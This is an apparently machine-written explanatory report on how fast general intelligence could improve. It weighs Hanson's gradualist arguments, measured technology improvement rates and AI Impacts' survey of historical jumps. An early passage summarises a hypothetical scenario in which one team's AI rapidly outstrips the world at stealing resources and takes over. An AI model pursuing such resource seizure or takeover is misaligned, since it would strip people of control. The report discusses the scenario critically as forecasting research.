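# Rates of change in complex engineered and social systems, and what they imply about how fast general intelligence could improve

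## What the argument from slowly changing systems claims

General intelligence is the ability to perform well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Forecasters disagree about how fast machines could gain it and then surpass the human level, partly because they disagree about whether the history of other complex systems is relevant. Long records show how quickly economies, cities, software and institutions change. These records are evidence about how fast general intelligence could improve if minds resemble such systems, but they may be irrelevant if minds are a different kind of thing.

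Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for the resemblance since at least 2008, when he debated it with the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. Hanson argues against a scenario called a hard takeoff, a "foom" or a local intelligence explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his description of it. In the scenario, a small team with one AI system and tiny resources finds a big innovation in software architecture. The team and the AI then quickly find several related innovations together. Within days to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at innovating, and it takes over.

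### Hanson's premises

The tidiest version of the argument is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), the notes of a talk between Hanson and the grant-making organisation's staff. It starts from the observation that systems with many parts, such as biological, ecological, economic and software systems, typically improve through many small changes to many details, and seldom through a new central design.

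Hanson's blog post *Is The City-ularity Near?* applies this argument to cities. By its estimates, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city fits together, but nobody deeply understands how it does so. Someone with a complete theory of cities could in principle build a better one on an empty site and make trillions of dollars. People don't worry about this happening, because cities work by getting a great many details right. Every change has drawbacks as well as hoped-for benefits, and a planner starting from scratch would have to know in advance which changes were good ideas. Hanson argues that minds are also full of parts that depend on each other in this way.

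The next premise is that the more modules a system has (working parts, each with its own structure or algorithm), the less the whole system gains when one of them improves. Hanson gives no numbers, but a simple example illustrates the effect. Suppose a task passes through a series of modules that each take the same time, and an inventor doubles the speed of one. The task runs 33% faster with two modules, about 5% faster with ten, and about 0.5% faster with a hundred.

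Hanson then counts the brain among these systems. It appears to contain many modules with different structures, and a single cognitive task may use many of them. A few insights would therefore not be enough to raise a machine to or above human level all at once. According to the notes, this view of the brain's complexity is the main reason Hanson thinks a hard takeoff is very unlikely.

He gave a longer version in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with a research group that studies how AI might develop. He argued that most of the value in any toolkit, such as what a student learns at school or what a company knows how to do, lies in a large number of specific tools, and rather little of it in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small, and even a large improvement to a valuable tool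 will be a small part of total progress. Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones. He thinks that intelligence is no lumpier than anything else, and that research on innovation sizes supports this.

The interview also uses an analogy to explain why a brain might look simpler than it is. Ordinary programs spend most of their running time in a few lines of code, perhaps 90% of it in 100 lines out of 100,000. The brain runs its parts in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A researcher who understood that 90% would seem nearly finished but would still lack almost all of the code, including everything that handles rare situations. This is a good warning against judging progress by the volume of brain understood. But the analogy assumes that the brain has the equivalent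 of the other 99,900 lines, and that no simple learning process could write them.

The argument also claims that an innovation rarely benefits only the group that made it. Most innovations apply within one industry. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that Google's software gave it a large lead in its own business, but that this lead was small beside the world economy. Other groups also copy an innovation or trade with the innovator, as they did with farming and industry. The first group to acquire something new sometimes won outright, but only in prehistory, when copying and trading were hard. To take over by itself, an AI would have to need nothing from anyone else in any domain, which Hanson finds unlikely.

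The premises about the brain are the least well supported part of the argument. The passage that Muehlhauser reproduces lists fifteen objections to a local explosion, each in a line or less. Among them are that architecture matters less in brains, as in cities and ecosystems, than "a mass of capable detail", and that human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly. One reader complained below the post that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson told AI Impacts that an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would change his mind, as would experiments in which AI researchers vary a system's architecture separately from the effort they put into filling it out. He said that an architecture that makes a system 10% better hardly affects when advanced AI arrives, but one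 that makes it ten or a hundred times better could let one team suddenly pull far ahead.

Open Philanthropy's staff held a different view in the 2016 conversation, based partly on talks with AI researchers. They saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as important as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), would solve most or all of the remaining problems. A small set of learning algorithms could still produce a very complicated system. In that case the module arithmetic above would no longer apply, because improving the learning algorithm would improve every module it trains. Yudkowsky has replies to this claim, which the report tests later, with the arguments over whether general intelligence resembles these systems.

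### Slow, smooth, shared and delayed

People who cite slowly changing systems in this debate often treat four claims as one: that progress will be slow, that it will be smooth, that many actors will share in it, and that its effects on society will lag behind the capabilities themselves. The claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

Slowness is a matter of the improvement rate, which is the yearly proportional gain in some measure of performance, or the yearly fall in cost. Researchers have measured it directly for some technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) draws on performance records for 30 of them and uses patent data to estimate the rates of others. Any steady rate converts into a doubling time, the time the measure takes to double:

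doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

Here r is the yearly gain as a fraction. At a gain of 19% a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.174, or about four years. At 3% a year, it is about 23 years.

Smoothness means the absence of discontinuities. A discontinuity is a jump above a measure's previous trend, and its size is expressed in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the measure had been rising by 40 units a year, the same gain would have been on trend.

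The steeper the existing trend, the larger a jump must be to count as a discontinuity. At 19% a year, ten years of progress is a nearly sixfold improvement. For a measure that doubles every four months, it is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion, so the absence of a ten-year jump in that measure would not rule out very large jumps.

Some trends are both steep and smooth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) describes its original data, for 2019 to 2025, as a smooth trend, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months, or more than tripling each year. A measure that doubled every four months would grow eightfold a year without any jumps.

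Hanson's premises don't rule this out, because they are about the size of each step. Speed also depends on how many steps researchers take in a year, and a field with more people, more money or automated researchers can take many more.

Hanson cares about smoothness partly because it gives warning. In the 2019 interview he imagined AI arriving in a single lump, at an unknown date, with an average wait of two centuries. Every year would then carry a chance of about 1 in 200, next year included, and there would be a case for preparing at once. If progress comes in many small pieces instead, the total wait might vary by only 10% or so around its average, and people can judge roughly how far along they are. (The two centuries served as an illustration. His actual forecast belongs with the measurements of AI's own progress.)

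How widely progress is shared is a separate question. Local improvement is progress within one system or organisation, as in the takeover scenario. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it across the world rather than inside one dominant system. He conceded to Open Philanthropy that massive increases in growth rates might come in the near future, but thought it very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would cause them. His argument therefore doesn't imply that change would be gradual once AI can replace most workers.

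A capable technology can have little effect on society for a while because diffusion, the spread of an existing technology or practice among its possible users, takes time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismissed this explanation for AI's small effect as "cope", a comforting excuse, and argued that the models of the day lacked the abilities that broad economic value requires. If adoption is the bottleneck, the effects would keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving. Larger effects would come only with better models if Patel was right, but they might then come quickly.

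Economic effects can also be more abrupt than the technology behind them. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. In an example with invented numbers, the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year. It adds 0.1% to the economy in its first year, and in its tenth it adds about half of what the whole economy produced at the start. The AI part grows at a constant rate, but someone watching only total output would notice very little for years and then see an upheaval.

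The word "slow" has no settled meaning in this debate. AI Impacts gives two definitions of a slow takeoff, where a takeoff is the transition of advanced AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having taken over from Hanson as the main advocate of the gradualist view. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the world economy's current rate. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could therefore end far too soon to be slow by Bostrom's.

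### Which past cases to compare with

Each of these claims depends on a choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. The forecaster starts from the base rate (how often, or how fast, something happened in those past cases) and then considers what is special about the new case.

Hanson told Open Philanthropy that the past half-century of ordinary software development should be the benchmark for AI, unless someone has a specific reason to expect otherwise. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a broader benchmark, technologies in general. It concludes that someone who knew nothing in particular about artificial general intelligence (AGI) should think a large discontinuity quite unlikely. It then reviews the reasons to think AGI is unusual and finds none of them convincing, but calls the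 question open.

The forecast changes considerably with the choice of reference class. A world economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in 23 years, a technology that improves by 19% a year doubles in four, and METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecaster might instead use the evolution of humans from other hominids, in which success increased vastly over a short evolutionary time. That class has only one member, and AI Impacts doubts that it shows a jump in intelligence at all, because evolution was not selecting for most of what humans now excel at.

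In the 2019 interview, Hanson also contrasted the outside view, which relies on the record of similar cases, with the inside view of experts who believe they can see something special in this one. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts objected that some people who expect AI soon also take an outside view, but use a different model. They extrapolate the growth of computing power and estimate how much a powerful system would need. Hanson was willing to argue on those terms, but he thought computing power was clearly insufficient by itself. He said machines had long had more computing power than a cockroach but still could not do everything a cockroach does.

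The argument's reference class consists of systems with many interdependent parts. General intelligence belongs in it only if whatever produces intelligence is also such a system, including in how it learns, which Open Philanthropy's staff doubted. Enough historical records of economies, cities and software may make the base rate for the class quite firm, but they can't establish that intelligence belongs in it. Hanson similarly told AI Impacts that the argument depends on whether intelligence is different.

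## Measured improvement rates across technologies

Technologies improve at very different rates. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled, while coal still cost about what it had in 1890, after inflation. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used this comparison in *How predictable is technological progress?* to ask whether such trends are steady enough to support a forecast.

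### How researchers build the records

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains 398 performance measurements of 30 technologies, a few of which go back to the nineteenth century. Each technology has its own metric, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram or the bushels of hybrid corn an acre yields. To find a technology's improvement rate, researchers keep only the measurements that beat every earlier one and plot the logarithm of performance against the year. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and its slope is the improvement rate.

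The lines fit well, with time accounting for 73% to 99% of the variation in plotted performance, depending on the technology. This is partly due to the method, because a series of records can only rise and would not show any decline. Some of the series are also very short, with five observations each for 3D printing and fuel cells.

Other records track the cost of one unit. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies over spans of 10 to 39 years. Cost can be used to compare beer with memory chips, which share no other metric. But price per unit misses changes in the unit itself, such as the large improvement in the television sets included in Farmer and Lafond's data.

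### Two laws that are hard to tell apart

The first regularity in these records is the generalised Moore's law, in which performance grows exponentially with time:

Q(t) = Q0 exp(kt)

Q0 is the performance at the start, t is the time in years and k is the technology's own rate. Gordon Moore's original observation was about computer chips, where the number of transistors doubled about every two years. Nagy and colleagues found that information technology differs from other technologies only in how fast it improves. Beer production and gas pipelines follow the same kind of curve, but with a much smaller k.

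The second is Wright's law, in which cost depends on how much of the product people have ever made:

c = c0 y^(-a)

Here y is cumulative production, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and a is a constant for each technology. Every doubling of y multiplies the unit cost by 2^(-a), so the percentage saving is the same each time. At a = 0.32, the saving is 20%.

Theodore Wright published his law relating cost to cumulative production in 1936, in a study of aeroplane costs. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, so the original law did not cover new designs. Later researchers applied it to whole product categories, including new designs. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies it to space launches, where a 1% rise in the total payload capacity ever launched went with a 0.34% fall in the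 cost per kilogram, or a fall of about 21% for each doubling of that total.

Early studies suggested a saving of about 20% was typical. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think this figure almost certainly reflects a biased sample. Among their own 51 technologies, the estimated savings include about 5% for wind turbines and about 69% for isopropyl alcohol.

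The two laws sound like rival theories, since one ties progress to the calendar and the other to production. However, they make the same prediction whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose it grows at a rate g, so that y = y0 exp(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = c0 (y0 exp(gt))^(-a) = (c0 y0^(-a)) exp(-agt)

The term in brackets is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate a × g, as in the generalised Moore's law. Devendra Sahal derived this in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it in their data. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate a at 0.380 and g at 0.318. The product, 0.121, matches the rate they measure directly from the price history.

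In most industries production grew roughly exponentially, which makes it very hard to tell whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right. Adding up all past production also smooths out the good and bad years. When Nagy and colleagues tested the laws on past data, Wright's law forecast slightly better. Lafond and colleagues also found a slight advantage, but their Wright's law forecasts used the actual figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

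Wright's law and Moore's law give very different forecasts when production growth changes. If growth in cumulative solar production halved, prices would fall by about 6% a year under Wright's law but still by 12% under Moore's. A production boom would speed up progress only under Wright's law. So unless time itself is the cause of progress, a historical doubling time is a poor upper bound on how fast a technology can improve when it suddenly receives far more effort. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that higher production causes lower costs, either. Lower costs may also be raising production, because cheaper goods sell better.

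### How far ahead the trends hold

A trend line fitted to past data looks more reliable than it would have been for forecasting at the time. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested forecasts that used only earlier data. They took six years of cost data for a technology, forecast its costs for up to the next twenty years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They did this 6,391 times across 53 technologies.

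Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

The drift is the technology's average yearly change, and the noise is whatever else happened that year. In an ordinary trend-line model, costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk they don't, and the technology simply continues from its new position. Errors therefore pile up, at a rate that one can calculate. Apart from a correction for small samples, the expected squared error is

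K² (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly noise, τ is how many years ahead the forecast is, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from new noise accumulating, and the second, which is larger for long-range forecasts, comes from error in the estimated drift. A forecast 20 years ahead has a typical error of ten times K when m = 5 and about six times K when m = 20.

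The actual forecast errors grew with the forecasting distance much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fit the data once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good years tending to follow good years. At the longest distances, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond predicted in 2015 that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies roughly 15 cents a watt in 2030. They also gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. That is a wide range of outcomes for a technology that had improved steadily for decades, and I expect anyone extrapolating a younger trend to need a wider one.

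Technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, the yearly noise, K, rises by about 0.76 for every unit of improvement rate. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their set, had a rate of 0.84 and yearly noise of 0.83, so its progress varied widely from year to year. For a technology that improves at 10% a year or more, the typical noise is a little under one year's progress. A jump of ten years' progress in a single year would be at least ten times the typical noise, which is practically impossible under the model's bell-shaped distribution. This supports smooth progress only as far as the model holds, and the data do contain some breaks in trend. Direct searches for jumps are a better test.

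The sample is also biased towards technologies that improved steadily. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined cane sugar. Technologies that failed early rarely leave a long cost series. The results therefore describe technologies that improved, and forecasts should be less confident when it isn't yet known whether a technology will improve.

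### A survey of 1,757 technologies

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted 97% of the US patent system into 1,757 domains. The inventions in each domain perform the same function using the same scientific principles. The 30 technologies with measured improvement rates cover less than 15% of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

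For the rest, the survey relies on a patent's centrality, which is high when many chains of citations run through it. Domains whose patents cite very central patents tend to improve quickly. Triulzi and Magee describe a check in which the researchers repeatedly fitted this relationship on a random half of the 30 measured technologies and used it to predict the other half. The survey then applied the fitted relationship to every domain.

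The average estimated improvement rate was 19.2% a year, and 82.7% of domains fell below 25%. Estimates ranged from 1.9% to 228.8%. For the journal version, MIT News gives a range of 2% (mechanical hair and wrinkle removal) to 216% (systems for exchanging information over several channels). The domains estimated to improve faster than computer chips were mostly in software and algorithms. Domains with more patents did not improve much faster.

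These percentages are exponents, the k in the generalised Moore's law, because the measured rates behind them are slopes on a logarithmic plot. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, which is 3.6 years for the average domain, slightly less than the four years that a yearly gain of 19% would imply. The difference hardly matters for slow domains but is large for the fastest. An exponent of 2.288 means nearly tenfold growth each year and a doubling time of 3.6 months, whereas a yearly gain of 228.8% would mean doubling every seven months.

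| Domain | k | Growth in one year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest estimate | 0.019 | 1.02 times | 36 years | 1.2 times |
| Average estimate | 0.192 | 1.21 times | 3.6 years | 6.8 times |
| Fastest measured (optical telecommunications) | 0.651 | 1.9 times | 1.1 years | 670 times |
| Fastest estimate | 2.288 | 9.9 times | 3.6 months | 9 billion times |

The estimate in the last row is doubtful because it extends the fitted relationship far beyond its data. None of the 30 measured technologies improved at even a third of that rate. The relationship is also exponential, so at high centrality, small differences in centrality produce large differences in the estimated rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrality is 0.675 for 3D printing and 0.782 for electronic computation, and this difference nearly doubles the estimated rate, from 0.516 to 1.020.

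The measured rate for electronic computation is 0.33, a third of the estimate. The method also overestimates the rate for hybrid corn fourfold and underestimates the rate for passenger aircraft by half. An average over 1,757 domains may still be roughly right despite errors like these, but the estimate for any one domain is a rough guess. The estimates are hardest to check in software. Singh told MIT News that researchers in that field have rarely if ever made the long-run performance measurements that the method requires.

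### What the rates say about intelligence

Records of exponential improvement support the claim that progress is usually smooth much more strongly than the claim that it will be slow. The estimated rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so any forecast of speed depends on the reference class. Batteries, with a measured exponential rate of 0.07 per year, take about ten years to double their performance, while wireless communication, at 0.504, takes about 17 months. In mathematical models, some of this spread comes from differences in how many parts a designer must change together.

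Hanson's benchmark for AI is ordinary software. Taken at face value, the survey puts much of software among the fastest-improving technologies, which makes his benchmark hard to use in an argument for slow progress. But software is the part of the survey with the least measurement behind it.

A measured improvement rate also depends on the choice of metric. If the width of a component shrinks at a rate k, the number of components that fit in a given area grows at 2k. When a metric multiplies several qualities together, its rate is the sum of their separate rates. Triulzi and Magee's metric for 3D printing multiplies speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost, while their metric for batteries is energy per kilogram. This difference may explain some of the gap between their rates of 0.376 for 3D printing and 0.07 for batteries. General intelligence has no agreed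 unit, so its measured improvement rate could vary just as much with the choice of test.

The measured rate of improvement in spacecraft depends on the metric and the period. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, note that the launch mass of missions beyond Earth shows little or no trend. They used the working life of the spacecraft instead and found that it doubled every seven years. For NASA's missions after 1990, the doubling time was 17 years.

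Rates of exponential improvement can also change. The number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes S-shaped curves, in which growth slows as a technology matures, as an alternative to a single exponential. But studies that Farmer and Lafond cite found that computers improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, which suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

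The rate of improvement in coal power changed even more sharply. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the technology in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next eighty years. It then stayed at 32–34% for about half a century. Construction costs fell until 1970 and rose for the next twenty years, partly because of pollution controls. A forecast made in 1960 by extrapolating the previous eighty years of rising efficiency would have been wrong almost immediately.

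## Historical searches for sudden jumps in technology

History contains many technological jumps worth ten years of progress, although a random-walk model of technology costs implies they should almost never happen. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched for such jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found more than Katja Grace, who wrote up the results, had expected.

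### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts mostly looked for jumps where someone already suspected one. It collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and image searches for graphs with abrupt turns. It also paid for suggestions, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that strong historical examples could earn between $50 and $500.

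The researchers then looked for metrics with usable historical data. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they left out metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump and metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They also ignored first appearances, such as a company building its first scooter, because a rise from zero to one on a previously flat trend counts as infinitely many years of progress.

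For each data point with at least two earlier ones, they estimated how fast the metric had been improving. They treated the past trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. The size of a discontinuity is then

discontinuity in years = (progress since the last data point ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed

For an exponential trend, both the progress and the rate are measured on a logarithmic scale. The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so a century without progress followed by a sudden jump of a century's worth of progress does not count as a discontinuity.

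Superconductors give a clean example. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists would like that temperature to be as high as possible. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020), the record rose gradually from around 4 kelvin after the discovery of superconductivity in 1911, and was still below 30 kelvin until 1986. That year, a new kind of ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and by then the record had risen at an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin:

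(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Later that year, a third ceramic reached 105 kelvin. The extra 12 kelvin would have equaled 29 years of progress at the old rate, but AI Impacts counts it as 10 years, which implies that its estimate of the past rate had already risen to about 1.2 kelvin a year. A jump raises this estimate, so the next jump counts as fewer years of progress than it otherwise would.

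AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress, large if it equals at least 100, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Columbus's second voyage shows why the robust label is needed, because it was calculated to be 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speeds. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) attributes this to causes other than technology: crossing times vary, the crew had experience, and Columbus, unlike on his first voyage, was aiming for the place he reached.

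The size of even a robust discontinuity can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead, and the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of their exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. AI Impacts still judged the discontinuity robust, but someone who trusts the hyperbola would not count it as a large one.

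### Ten large jumps

The investigation found 63 events that put some metric at least ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of them produced large, robust discontinuities. The other 53 include five that were robust but moderate, such as the Burj Khalifa skyscraper, and 48 with past trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. (These are the counts on the current page. Earlier versions covered fewer cases and gave lower totals.)

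| Year | Event | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
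| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

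Four of the ten are records for crossing the Atlantic, where a new technology counts only once it can make the whole crossing. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how this produced the jump of 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been six years ahead of the trend, too little to qualify as a jump. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. By the time one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, aeroplanes had become much faster, and sixteen years of gradual improvement entered the record at once. The crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's.

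The missile jump happened in a similar way. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can go far only by going fast. To cross the Atlantic, it must reach about 7,000 knots. Rockets had been improving faster than aeroplanes, and Grace points out that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump. So forecasters can anticipate a discontinuity in one metric if they also watch the metric that is about to cross a threshold.

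In other cases, somebody decided to build something extreme. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. It never filled its holds, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cables. The Paris Gun, built to frighten Parisians, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. But it was a poor weapon, with a small payload and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one.

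The nuclear and superconductor jumps followed discoveries in basic physics. By Grace's rounded figures, explosives became about four times as powerful per unit of weight over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were then about 2,250 times as powerful as the best of them. That jump equals between five and six fourfold improvements, so it would have taken more than 5,000 years at the earlier rate, or about 7,000 using the exact data. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.

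Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, however. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development costs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920 (both figures are in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests as a general explanation that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements on them and find many small ones.

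The rest of the data fit this explanation fairly well. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they come to the purpose of the activity. Sixteen were product features that are desirable but not the main point, such as the size of a ship. They account for 73 of all 88 discontinuities and 32 of the 39 large ones. Six metrics came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Together they had two discontinuities, neither of them large. Six metrics is a small sample, but anyone who uses these data to forecast AI has to decide which kind of metric general intelligence resembles. A score on a broad range of useful work looks more like the second kind, though one narrow test may be closer to the first.

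Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor jump, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old rate.

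### Famous advances that produced no jump

Some celebrated inventions, such as penicillin, do not appear as large jumps in the data. Doctors quickly adopted penicillin as the preferred treatment for syphilis, and deaths from the disease in the United States fell rapidly in the 1940s. But AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no discontinuity in those deaths between 1916 and 2015 worth ten or more years of progress. The largest departure from the trend was worth five years and came in about 1940. Penicillin probably did not cause it, because by 1942 American manufacturers had made only enough to treat ten people.

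The older treatment with arsenic and bismuth apparently cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, but it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a curative dose. Penicillin took about eight days. That was an enormous improvement for patients, but the arsenic drugs had been an enormous improvement on mercury only about thirty years earlier. Treatment was already improving so quickly that even an advance as large as penicillin could stay close to the trend.

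Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but AI Impacts considers the data too poor to call this result robust. Optical fibre made no jump in telecommunications performance. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in either of the two AI trends it examined. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at labelling images in 2012 drew wide attention to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in its contest. That comparison is weak because the contest had been running for only two years.

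### Estimating a base rate from chosen cases

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, but it had picked the trends partly because they seemed likely to contain one. It says that it did not try to estimate how often discontinuities occur in arbitrary trends, and that its figures are at most a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Even as an upper bound, these estimates are imperfect because they could omit real jumps. The researchers studied some trends only over limited periods, and they left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. Their method requires a clear earlier trend, which excludes jumps in fields with sparse records, and it never counts the first appearance of something new. However, the researchers deliberately searched for jumps, which probably raises the estimates more than these omissions lower them.

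With those warnings, AI Impacts calculated several rates for large, robust discontinuities:

| Way of counting | Average across the trends |
|---|---|
| Chance per trend per year | 0.1% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
| Share of total progress | 14% |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of 140 because one measures how often jumps happen per year and the other measures how much progress comes from them. Suppose a metric takes a thousand years to rise from 0 to 100, and 14 of those points arrive in a single jump. The chance of a jump in any given year is 0.1%, but the jump accounts for 14% of the progress. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends include thousands of years in which little happened.

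The yearly figure is the better starting point for estimating whether a jump will happen next year. But the takeoff debate is mostly about whether machines will go from below human level to above it all at once, so the 14% figure is more relevant because it covers a whole stretch of progress. It may be too high because of how AI Impacts chose the trends, but it is far from negligible.

Grace came to think discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. At first, many suggested cases turned out to be smooth, and she took the difficulty of finding good ones as evidence that few existed. Later the team received better suggestions, and found jumps where it wasn't especially looking for them. She expects some of the details to be wrong, because the team kept finding errors, but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three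 entries.

### What tends to happen around a major advance

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns, drawn from the same cases. They are impressions from several years of research, not statistical findings, and Korzekwa estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

The first version of a technology is nearly always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took most of a day to send about a hundred words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed completely within weeks. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors give up everything else to make something work at all. The clearest exception is the nuclear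 bomb. Its builders were short of material and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything.

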